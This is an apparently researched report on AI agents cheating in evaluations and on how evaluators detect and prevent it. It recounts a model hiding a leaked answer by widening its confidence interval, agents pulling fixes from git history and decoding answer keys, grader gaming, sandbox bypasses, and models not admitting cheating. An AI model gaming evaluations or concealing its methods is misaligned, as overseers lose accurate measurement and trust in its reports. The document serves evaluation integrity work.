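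The model could probably have passed honestly. Anthropic separately reports that Mythos Preview found the grader's test set in a time-series forecasting task and trained its forecasting model on it. This may well be the same task. After excluding trials that failed its validation checks, Anthropic still recorded an error of 4.55 for Mythos Preview on the hard version, better than the threshold of 5.3. The lack of a working legitimate route might explain the o1 case, but it does not explain the extraction here if the two tasks are the same.

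The model did not take every such opportunity. For the sandbagging check, Anthropic had another Claude model score 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview or its so-called helpful-only variants taking dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the twenty it rated most suspicious. In four of these, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat but declined to use it on ethical grounds, in some cases scoring zero as a result. In two others it considered the same choice and submitted the cheating answer, and in two more it altered the scoring system to return perfect scores.

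These counts cannot be used to estimate how often the model extracted answers. The screening was mainly for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort, though it also covered anything else unusual. It could have missed a run in which the model read an answer file, used it without comment and scored well. Anthropic had not seen earlier Claude models both cheat and hide it in similar tests, but it acknowledges that those models may just have found fewer chances to cheat.

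Anthropic also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. The review flagged the model in about 0.2% of training episodes for extending its access after something had blocked it. This included recovering information that a task had deliberately hidden. Other forms, such as reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface, need not involve an answer, so the share of episodes in which the model extracted one could be much smaller. Prompts that asked the model to avoid such actions did not always work.

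### An answer seen by accident

An earlier version of Mythos Preview found an answer by accident while working on a question that required a numerical estimate, in an internal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The answer was in a database the model could search, in records it had been instructed not to read. While debugging an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer.

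Mythos Preview submitted the leaked figure and did not mention how it had got it. It also had to supply a confidence interval, a range that expresses how uncertain an estimate is. The model widened this interval to avoid raising questions, writing that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". If the true figure were 50, for example, a range from 49.9 to 50.1 would invite questions, while one from 45 to 55 would look like the product of ordinary analysis.

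In Anthropic's slightly different summary of what seems to be the same episode, the model tried to solve the question independently after seeing the answer, and reasoned that its submission must not be too accurate. In both accounts, the model saw the answer by accident and then concealed that it had.

Anthropic investigated whether the search was an accident by examining features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers have matched to concepts. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features that the researchers associate with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion as the model built the interval. The labels are the researchers' interpretations, so they can't prove what the model intended, but they are consistent with the order of events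 in the transcript.

The model could have worked out an estimate from the permitted data, as intended. But the ban on reading the records was only an instruction, and any broad enough search of the database returned them. A database account without access to those records would have stopped both careless and deliberate searches from returning them.

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version of Mythos Preview. That rate covers concealment of any kind, mostly in everyday work with no reference answer to find, and Anthropic cautions that it could be higher in other settings. It excludes cases where the model used a leaked answer without visibly trying to hide it. A model that deliberately keeps its results believable would also avoid the high scores that exposed o3 on RE-Bench.

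## Case reports: fixes left in repository history and on the web

In most of the cases so far, an evaluator stored an answer and failed to protect it. Answers are harder to protect in benchmarks built from past bug fixes, because the fixes were public before the benchmarks existed.

SWE-bench Verified is the best known of these benchmarks. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each bug, the benchmark keeps the developers' repair, called the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. The agent receives the original bug report, called an issue, and the code as it was before the repair. According to Epoch AI, the tests that failed because of the bug must pass after the agent's change, and a selection of tests that passed before must still pass.

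This gives evaluators realistic problems with solutions known to work. But evaluators usually build the sandbox by copying the project's whole repository, including later versions, and resetting it to the task's starting point.

### Why resetting a repository leaves the fix in place

Most software projects keep their history in Git, which stores each version of the code as a commit. A commit is a snapshot of all the files, with a message and a pointer to the previous commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why later commits survive a reset.

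Suppose a project has four commits, A, B, C and D, in that order, and C fixes a bug. The evaluator resets the repository to B, so the files contain the bug again. An ordinary history listing now shows only B and A, because each commit points only to the one before it. But C and D are still in Git's database, and any reference that points to D also leads to C. References include branches, tags and the local records of branches in the remote repository, which is usually the public original.

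Removing the link to the remote copy deletes some of these references but none of the commits. Git discards a commit only when it cleans its database. By default, it keeps unreferenced commits for a grace period, and it keeps any commit listed in the reflog, which records where each reference used to point.

| What the evaluator has done | Where the agent could still find C |
|---|---|
| Reset the files to B | Branches, tags, remote records, the reflog, the database |
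| Removed the link to the remote copy | Local branches, tags, the reflog, the database |
| Removed every later branch and tag as well | The reflog, the database |
| Cleared the reflog and cleaned the database as well | Nowhere in the repository |

*Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of coding agents, also warns against deleting only the references, because anyone with a commit's identifier can still display the commit. The researchers cleaned the database, then checked it for later commits. If any remained, they cancelled the run before the agent started.

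An agent can find the right commit by searching the history instead of reading thousands of them. Developers often put the issue number in the commit message, and the agent can also search for words from the issue.

### The SWE-bench Verified discovery

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the leak in a public issue on SWE-bench's repository, titled *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*. One example was a run by Claude 4 Sonnet on pytest-6202, a task about a bug in a popular Python testing tool. The agent searched the commits on all branches and found the later fix. It reasoned that the developers had already fixed the bug in newer versions of pytest, and that it should apply the same fix to version 5.2.4, the one it was working on.

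In addition to branches, agents read tags and reflogs that led to the gold patch, according to Gui's summary of the reports from that time.

The SWE-bench maintainers described the leak as an ordinary bug. They already had code to remove later history and had thought it was sufficient. They changed that code and began releasing new containers without the relevant commits. They had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and said that only recent models seemed to exploit it. They guessed that reward hacking in training might be the reason, an explanation similar to METR's account of o3.

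One maintainer said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs and had not changed the overall trends. The maintainer linked to a comment as support, but a critic objected that it described only "a quick preliminary search". According to the same comment, there was no method for checking existing transcripts automatically. The critic still thought the low estimate was probably right.

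The estimate is plausible, but a preliminary search is not enough to establish it. Each of the 500 tasks counts for 0.2 percentage points, so an agent that copied the fix in 1% of its runs would gain at most one point. That would matter little to the trend over several years, though it could reorder two closely ranked models. The estimate may also not hold for long, given the maintainers' observation about recent models. If newer models are more inclined to search the history, the share of affected runs would grow wherever the leak remained.

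Fixes did remain in the repository history of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in programming languages other than Python. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that the code that built the benchmark's containers removed later commits only from Python projects. For other projects, it removed the link to the remote copy but left the local history intact. Agents could take the number of a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before accepting it) from the task description and use it to find the fix.

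When Zheng and colleagues removed the later commits, none of the eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8 percentage points, or 24 of the 300 tasks. The researchers ran each model only once under each condition, so chance may account for some of the difference, but a drop that large would be unlikely if the leak were negligible.

### SWE-bench Pro and the DeepSWE reports

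As scores on SWE-bench Verified approached their ceiling, developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It had the same flaw, since its containers start at the right commit but can keep later branches, tags and reflogs, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Connor Adams reported the problem in 2026 in a public issue on the benchmark's repository titled *Git Reward Hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS*.

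When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran SWE-Bench Pro, it saw agents take fixes from the repository history and from the web. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that in response, CAIS moved the history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new repository with a single commit, and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked the main GitHub addresses, since GitHub hosts the original public repositories. But the hidden folder was still on the agent's machine, so an agent that searched the whole disk might have found it. CAIS warns that more capable models may get around its changes.

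DataCurve, a startup that sells coding data to AI developers, studied this behaviour in Claude models while working on its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026) of a conference talk on the work, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from Git history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. These figures are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the talk did not give the number of runs or separate the results by benchmark.

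Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, an article on a curated news site, gives a different account. It places the leak in DeepSWE's own containers, where Claude Opus supposedly read the merged fix, and attributes about 18% of one Opus version's passes to the leak. This is a much stronger claim than one about the rate of attempts.

DataCurve's account contradicts Mentat's on where this happened. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the note on the benchmark's revision, acknowledges that the first version could have exposed later commits. But DeepSWE's tasks are original, so the history would contain a fix only if the project's developers had happened to add something similar. DataCurve searched the projects for such changes up to 5 June 2026, found none, and concluded that no model had gained from this kind of cheating in the first version. The talk emphasised Claude's behaviour on SWE-bench Pro,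 which is probably where the successful lookups took place.

The revised benchmark deletes later repository history, extracts the agent's committed changes and tests them in a new container. If Opus had depended on leaked fixes, its scores should have fallen. At four levels of reasoning effort, Opus 4.8's scores changed by between −3.4 and +1.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's changed by between −3.0 and +6.0. These results agree with DataCurve's search, but they do not isolate the effect of leaked fixes, because the revision also repaired dependencies and removed unreliable tests. The comparison does not include Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the versions named in the talk.

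Mentat also reports that somebody withdrew very low scores for a rival model after discovering that the testers had added the acceptance tests before the agent started work, which let the agent read them. Mentat's introduction says that the benchmark retracted its own scores, but the article attributes the scores to an unnamed auditor. DataCurve's note on the revision doesn't mention a withdrawal, so the report remains unconfirmed. The low scores are also odd, since seeing the tests should have helped the agent.

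The evidence is mixed on whether newer Claude models still search for fixes. Gui gave Opus 4.8 twenty hard tasks, three times each, after removing all later commits and blocking the network. The only behaviour that matched Gui's list of suspicious patterns was a search of installed packages in a task about a build failure. Gui considers this search ordinary engineering. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study by the coding-tool company Cursor in which the same model retrieved known fixes in most of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Gui's agents could only read the code and propose a plan, which may have made them behave differently.

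### When the task requires the web

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a study of security patches, points out that removing a fix from the repository's history does not help if the agent can download it. In bug-fixing tasks, an evaluator can usually prevent this by disconnecting the sandbox from the internet. Benchmarks that measure web research can't do the same, because their tasks require internet access.

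BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking this test and decoded the answer key in two runs. Rogero notes that 16 other attempts failed.

In the run described by The Decoder, a technology news site, the model began with ordinary searches for the answer. When these failed, it inferred that the question might be part of a benchmark. It went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. After identifying the benchmark as BrowseComp, it found the encrypted answers online, along with public code that contained the means to decode them.

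The encryption still keeps the answers out of ordinary search results and makes a model less likely to memorise them in training. But it cannot stop a solver that is looking for the answers and has access to the key. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to keep the answers or the key private, which would make it harder for other researchers to run the benchmark.

Anthropic later corrected the model's scores, and the effect was small. An improved search of the transcripts found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent result. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test where several agents worked together, the search flagged eleven solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents got eight right. Losing the other three lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

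An evaluator shouldn't assume that a model would have failed every question on which it found a leak. Marking all eleven answers wrong would have lowered the score almost four times as much as the repeated runs did. Some of the eleven may not have involved the answer key, because answers to benchmark questions also appear in academic papers and on other websites.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, also part of a search for test solutions, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the evaluation.

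### When looking up the answer is legitimate

Programmers read a project's history to find out when a fault appeared and why the code looks as it does, and they search the web for people who have had the same problem. Maintainers of an old version often copy a repair from a newer one, and Claude 4 Sonnet described its work on pytest in this way. If a user had asked it to copy the repair, finding the later commit would have been right. On SWE-bench it spoiled the score, because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can work out a repair from the code and the bug report.

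Evaluators commonly let agents read a repository's history only up to the task's starting commit. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to inspect that commit and its ancestors, but not later commits or code downloaded from the original project. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule to a language model that judges transcripts, and recommends comparing a commit's date with the starting commit's date. Issue numbers are less reliable. Django, a web framework, has numbered bug tickets and pull requests separately, so a commit that cites a higher number than another commit may be years older.

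One of Kim and colleagues' example runs, on a Django task, contains both permitted and forbidden research. The agent first found an old commit about the same database feature and read its changes, which they treat as normal debugging. Thirteen steps later, it downloaded the pull request that had fixed the bug it was working on, which included the gold patch and the new test. The agent then tried to run that test by name, although its copy of the project did not contain it. It submitted a change to the same lines as the gold patch, and the change passed.

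Evaluators disagree about less obvious cases. If an agent runs a routine command that lists commits on every branch and later commits appear, Gui counts this as honest work because the agent may not have been looking for them. Kim and colleagues count reading the future fix this way as a leak. Their rules also forbid obtaining the hidden tests, even if the agent never uses them.

Gui accepts a fix that the model remembers from training, since the model had that knowledge before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues allow a model to think about what the original developers might have done, but they count code written from a remembered fix as a shortcut. Two auditors could therefore agree on what the agents did in the same transcripts and still report quite different rates of cheating.

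Older history can also contain the answer. The study of security patches describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report contained a hint that a later change had brought back an old fault, so the agent searched the history for the original fix and found the commit with a single query. The study treats the result as a leak, although a human engineer would probably have done the same.

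*Code Isn't Memory* reports five similar cases in a review of 386 transcripts. In each, the agent displayed an old commit that changed one of the files in the gold patch. The paper counts these cases as leaks, but removing the commits would have altered the task.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by replacing the whole history with a single commit, as CAIS did, but the agent then loses information that a programmer would normally have. Superconductor, a company that had caught an agent searching GitHub for the true fix, kept the earlier commits, deleted the later ones, and blocked GitHub. Cursor prefers benchmarks made from private code, where agents can use their ordinary tools without finding a published solution.

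An agent can follow an evaluator's rule only if the instructions include it. Zheng and colleagues' prompt forbade network access and changes to the test files, so an agent could search the local history without breaking either rule. Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up solutions, so the judges applied a rule that the agents had not been given.

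## Transcript audits: how often extraction is detected

Most of the cases so far were found because someone noticed an odd score or read the right run. In an audit, evaluators check every run of an evaluation, including the ones that look ordinary, and count the cases they find. The runs produce far more text than people can read, so language models do most of the reading.

### From transcripts to a count

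CAISI had three language models review each transcript. Each reviewer received a rubric of known cheating risks, the agent's original score and the intended solution, such as a gold patch or a competition walkthrough. It had to identify any cheating, point to the messages where it happened, and give a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI's published figures include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistakes, but it can also exclude a case that one reviewer rated highly. For example, scores of 8, 5 and 1 average 4.7, so that case would be left out.

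Reviewers most need to know the intended solution when they audit security tasks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes reviewers raising false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, where organisers hide flags in many different ways. A reviewer that sees an agent open a file and find a flag can't easily tell whether the agent solved the challenge as intended or found a leak. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had walkthroughs of the challenges.

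CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much. For example, it first asked them to report any internet search, then read the results and narrowed the rubric. People can discard false alarms when they check the flagged cases, but they never see the cases the reviewers missed.

### Why the counts are lower bounds

METR compared two detection methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RE-Bench runs. One flagged unusually high scores, and the other used a language model to read the transcripts. Both raised many false alarms, so METR checked the flagged runs by hand. The language model had found four real cases and the score check had found three. Both methods found two of the same cases, so there were at least five in total.

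The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The score check found two of the four cases that the language model found, so it may find about half of all cases. It found three overall, which would mean there were six cases and both methods missed one. This assumes that a case one method misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is doubtful because a failed hack that the agent never mentions leaves neither a high score nor an obvious trace in the text. If the two methods tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher. Five known cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

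Automated judges can miss cheating in long transcripts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to audit 1,518 runs for the security company Dreadnode. They first read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that the judge did well on short ones but overlooked cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study had about 111 messages.

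They therefore added a program that searched every transcript for commands that suggested cheating, such as a search of the whole disk for files with names beginning with "flag". When the program found something the judge had not reported, the judge reviewed that step again, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The program could not have replaced the judge, because a command that reads a flag file is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine but is the goal of the exercise if the agent sends it to the target as part of an attack.

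*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases an audit missed. This takes a lot of reading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs and the language model flags 50. If people read 500 of the other 9,950 at random and find no cheating, the audit could still have missed about 60 cases, more than the number flagged.

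In the guide's example, a language model that detects refusals agreed almost perfectly with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but the command an agent uses to read an answer file may be one among hundreds. Dubois and colleagues list the loss of reliability in longer transcripts as an open question.

Very large investigations depend even more on automatic readers. When investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". The data also lacked a small part of the activity of the agents under investigation.

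### CAISI's rates by benchmark

Hamin and Edelman report the share of logs, each the record of one run, in which cheating led to a successful solution. Agents succeeded through solution contamination in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, and in 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. They succeeded through grader gaming in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and in 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known security flaws.

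These figures count answers that agents got from the internet, not answers extracted from the sandbox. On Cybench, agents found flags or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code on GitHub, or installed the newest version of a package and read its source. The flag that CAISI found in a task's configuration file is not among the counted examples, and CAISI does not say how many runs it affected. CAISI also searched for fixes taken from repository history and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

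The highest rate, 4.8%, involves no reference answer. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the run passed. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how those tasks were written.

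Averaging over models also hides differences between them. The SWE-bench Verified results cover five models, each with one run on 498 tasks. Both successful lookups came from o3, a rate of 0.4% for that model, and the other four models had none. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, a rate of 1.0%. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four successful lookups and o3 for the fourth. CAISI searched old logs that included many earlier models, so its averages probably understate the rates for the newest models of the time.

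CAISI found many more attempts than successes. All 14 models for which it reports flag guessing tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. If CAISI had counted attempts, including guesses, its Cybench rate for some models would have been above 50%.

### AISI's audit of cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat. Agents had to find flags in simulated systems within stated limits, and nobody prompted them to cheat. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had tried to cheat at any point. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how much it missed. AISI still presents the results as lower bounds.

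Each of the five models had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
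| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points in either direction. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore probably real, but the order of adjacent models in the table means little. The uncertainty is greater if the runs repeat the same tasks, as they usually do in such evaluations.

AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence. The table is consistent with this: all three OpenAI models have higher rates than both Anthropic models, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls between its two predecessors. But five models from two developers are too few to rule out a modest trend.

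Only some of these attempts were aimed at extraction. AISI lists probing the evaluation software for a leaked solution as a common method, along with searching the internet and attacking systems outside the task, including the machine the agent was running on. AISI does not give a percentage for probing in its text. Agents sometimes used more than one method in a run, so the shares for each method would not add up to the overall rate. The Decoder reports that the GPT models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

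In one evaluation, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, much as OpenAI had with o1-preview's broken container. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, though AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

The rates do not measure how much cheating raised the models' scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

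### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

An evaluator could also ask the agent whether it had done anything suspicious or forbidden. When AISI tried this, models did not consistently admit to their attempts, and they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described the action accurately but said it was allowed. AISI thinks the models may have misunderstood what was allowed, which is plausible in tasks that tell the agent to hack one system and leave another alone.

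This seems to conflict with o3's consistent admission to METR about its graphics-chip plan, but METR asked about one particular plan it had shown o3, while AISI asked a more general question. o3's answers also varied by task. METR found that on some tasks o3 reliably said its reward hacking was what the user wanted.

Written reasoning also often fails to reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases, because the model controls how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

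An earlier test by METR was more encouraging. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over o3's reasoning for 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 examples the classifier rated most suspicious. METR read them and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking, so the classifier's strongest detections were reliable. The test did not measure how often o3 had cheated without writing about it, which is the problem AISI found.

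### Cybench rates from 0.3% to 37.1%

At least three groups have audited Cybench runs for cheating, with very different results. CAISI found it in 0.3% of all logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Meerkat study, which audited several benchmarks, found it in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, involving four models. Kouremetis and colleagues' own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

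The study tested 22 models on the 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, with three versions of the prompt. In the version that didn't mention cheating, agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of the 506 runs, and 78 of the 210 passing runs (37.1%) involved cheating. Only one model never tried to cheat.

Part of the difference comes from the denominators, because CAISI's rate is a share of all runs. The 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

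Kouremetis and colleagues also define a cheated pass more broadly than CAISI does. They count any run in which the agent passed and showed any sign of cheating, even if the cheating contributed nothing, while CAISI's figure requires the cheating to have produced the solution. If an agent searches its own disk for a flag, finds none, and then breaks into the target as intended, only Kouremetis and colleagues would count the run as a cheated pass.

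Their estimates of how much cheating inflated the scores are therefore probably too high. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but only two cleanly, which they describe as fivefold inflation. When the prompt forbade cheating, GPT-5.4 passed eleven, nine of them cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from eight to twenty. Both models could evidently solve many challenges without the shortcuts they had taken, so removing every cheated pass underestimates their ability.

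Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already have suppressed cheating with default instructions against it. This does not explain the difference from CAISI, which also had not told agents that they could not look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. A likelier cause is that the Dreadnode agents had ready-made functions for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI's had to reach the web through general programming tools. The Dreadnode models were also newer.

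The headline figures combine two kinds of cheating. The first is searching the web for a challenge's flag or walkthrough, but searches for general techniques don't count. The second, which is close to extraction, is looking in the agent's own sandbox for flags, task settings or solution scripts. This includes failed attempts, such as looking for a flag file that doesn't exist.

### When the harness supplies the answer

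An audit of an agent's actions can miss an answer that reached the agent through its harness. Companies submit their own harnesses to Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard. The benchmark's *leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole, from cheating, in which the submitter changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

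Pilot, a harness from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder during setup, which bypassed the benchmark's usual safeguard of adding the tests only at the end. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own testing code for the submission. The maintainers removed Pilot and invited the company to submit again.

OpenBlock's harness, OB-1, had encrypted solutions in its program. The maintainers removed it, and the company apologised publicly. In an earlier submission, OpenBlock had changed the time limits, which gave the agent an advantage but did not give it any answers.

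The model would not have had to do anything unusual in either case. With Pilot, it could have found the tests while looking around the project, and a reviewer who didn't know the benchmark's normal layout might have seen nothing wrong. If a harness passes a stored solution to the model as advice, the answer may look in the transcript like something the model remembered. An auditor has to inspect the harness as well, or run the same model in a different harness and compare the results.

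ForgeCode's case is less clear. Its agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers group this with cheating by submitters, but they applied the penalty for reward hacking, a score of zero for the affected runs. The agent fetched the answers itself, but in later steps they would have looked like part of its instructions.

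These cases can distort estimates of how often models cheat. A harness can supply an answer on every task, so one design decision may affect hundreds of runs. Counting those runs would not show what the model does when it has to find a shortcut itself.

Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for all passing runs and has an agent review them for reward hacking. It checks for altered settings separately and relies on users to report cheating by submitters. Reviewing only passing runs is enough to correct a leaderboard, but it cannot show how often agents attempt reward hacking.

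### Which rates can be compared

The auditors also define cheating differently. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it undermines the measurement, whatever the agent had been told. AISI looks for broken rules and actions outside the task's scope. AISI therefore counts a run in which an agent attacks a forbidden machine and gains nothing, but CAISI's published rates exclude it. If an agent finds a loophole that no rule covers, CAISI counts the result, while AISI has to decide whether the loophole was within the task's scope.

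The accuracy of a rule-based count depends on the rules. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up additional information about the flaw, but it considered downloading the software's source code legitimate. An auditor who applied the instruction literally would have marked ordinary research as cheating. When CAISI rewrote its rules, the reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

Auditors sometimes cannot decide whether an agent cheated. On one RE-Bench task, agents that used forbidden operations often scored very well, but METR left the task out of its list of reward hacking because it could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instruction.

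| Audit | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | Solutions found online | All runs | 0.3% |
| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | Newer code found online | All runs | 0.1% |
| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming that worked | All runs | 0.2% |
| Hamin and Edelman, CVE-Bench | Grader gaming that worked | All runs | 4.8% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Cheating of any kind | Successful runs | 3.4% |
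| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Attempts | All runs | 33.0% |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Attempts | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |

None of these rates covers only answers taken from the test environment. METR's 0.7% rate for o3 on HCAST does not either, because it includes tampering. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, mentioned earlier, covers retrieved fixes, but it includes those from the web as well as from repository history.

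Among the Cybench figures, Meerkat's 3.4% and the 37.1% are the closest match because they have the same benchmark and denominator, though the models, tools and definitions differ. The two attempt rates can also be compared after adjusting for the rules agents were given. AISI's tasks had rules, whereas the 33.0% comes from agents that had web search and no rule against using it to find answers. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a plain prohibition, their attempt rate was 18.6%, much closer to AISI's range.

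Even then, the two audits disagree about individual models. AISI found a slightly higher rate for GPT-5.5 than for Claude Opus 4.7, but Kouremetis and colleagues found that, with the prohibition, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 21.7% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 8.7%. They ran each model only once on each of 23 challenges, so the 8.7% for GPT-5.5 represents two runs, and a single run changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

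## Experiments that change what the agent can reach

Several research groups have tested how much an environment's layout affects cheating by running models on the same tasks before and after moving an answer, locking a grader or closing a route to the web.

The share of runs in which an agent takes an answer is the share in which it tries, multiplied by the fraction of those attempts that work. If an agent tries in 30% of runs and 90% of its attempts work, it succeeds in 27% of runs. If the evaluator seals the answer completely, the agent never succeeds, even if it tries just as often. Most of the experiments measured successes or scores, so they are much better evidence about whether a layout stops extraction than about what agents try to do.

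### Answers left beside the task

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek a series of computing tasks in a sandbox without internet access. The tasks come in four families of six steps each:

- In the data pipeline family, the agent cleans raw event logs, trains a simple model on them and evaluates it.
- In log forensics, it looks for the cause of a fault in a large service log and writes a script to correct it.
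- In performance optimisation, it makes a slow program faster without changing the results.
- In multi-file reconstruction, it rebuilds a dataset from many compressed pieces.

The agent did the steps separately or in chains, in which later steps needed files from earlier ones. Its instructions did not mention cheating. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, but the ordinary version of the environment left checking scripts and extra data files where the agent could read them. Thaman chose this layout because many public benchmarks use a similar one.

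The benchmark recorded separately whether each run's result was correct and whether the agent had used an exploit, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. A reading of 50 unflagged runs turned up no missed exploits.

In one log task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte file and list the identifiers of requests that met certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, which are single commands or file operations. o3 listed the task folder, found an index file that the instructions did not mention, and copied the finished list of identifiers from it into its output. The run took two tool calls. It passed because the identifiers were correct, but the benchmark also recorded it as leakage.

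Leakage, the benchmark's closest category to answer extraction, made up 24% of exploits. In these, the agent gets answers, or decisive intermediate values, from information beside the task. The most common category, at 31%, was sequence manipulation, in which the agent skips a step and fakes its result. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read a checking script, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The agent had read the grader's code, as o3 did in some of METR's tests, but this code contained no answers, so moving the reference answers would not have prevented the exploit.

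Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 used them in 11.8% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The main categories for o3 and R1-Zero were tampering and sequence manipulation. Leakage was the main category for several models that rarely used exploits, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models may therefore rank differently by overall exploit rate than by extraction.

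### The separate effect of each hardening measure

Thaman then ran the tasks with four protective measures, first one at a time and then together:

- Reduced file access removed the extra data and left the agent only the inputs it needed for the current step.
- Randomised outputs gave each run its own file names, or a random code that had to reappear in the intermediate files, so an agent could not easily fake them.
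- Hardened boundaries protected the grader's files from changes and rejected any submission that broke a strict format.
- Step verification recomputed intermediate results to check that the agent had done the work.

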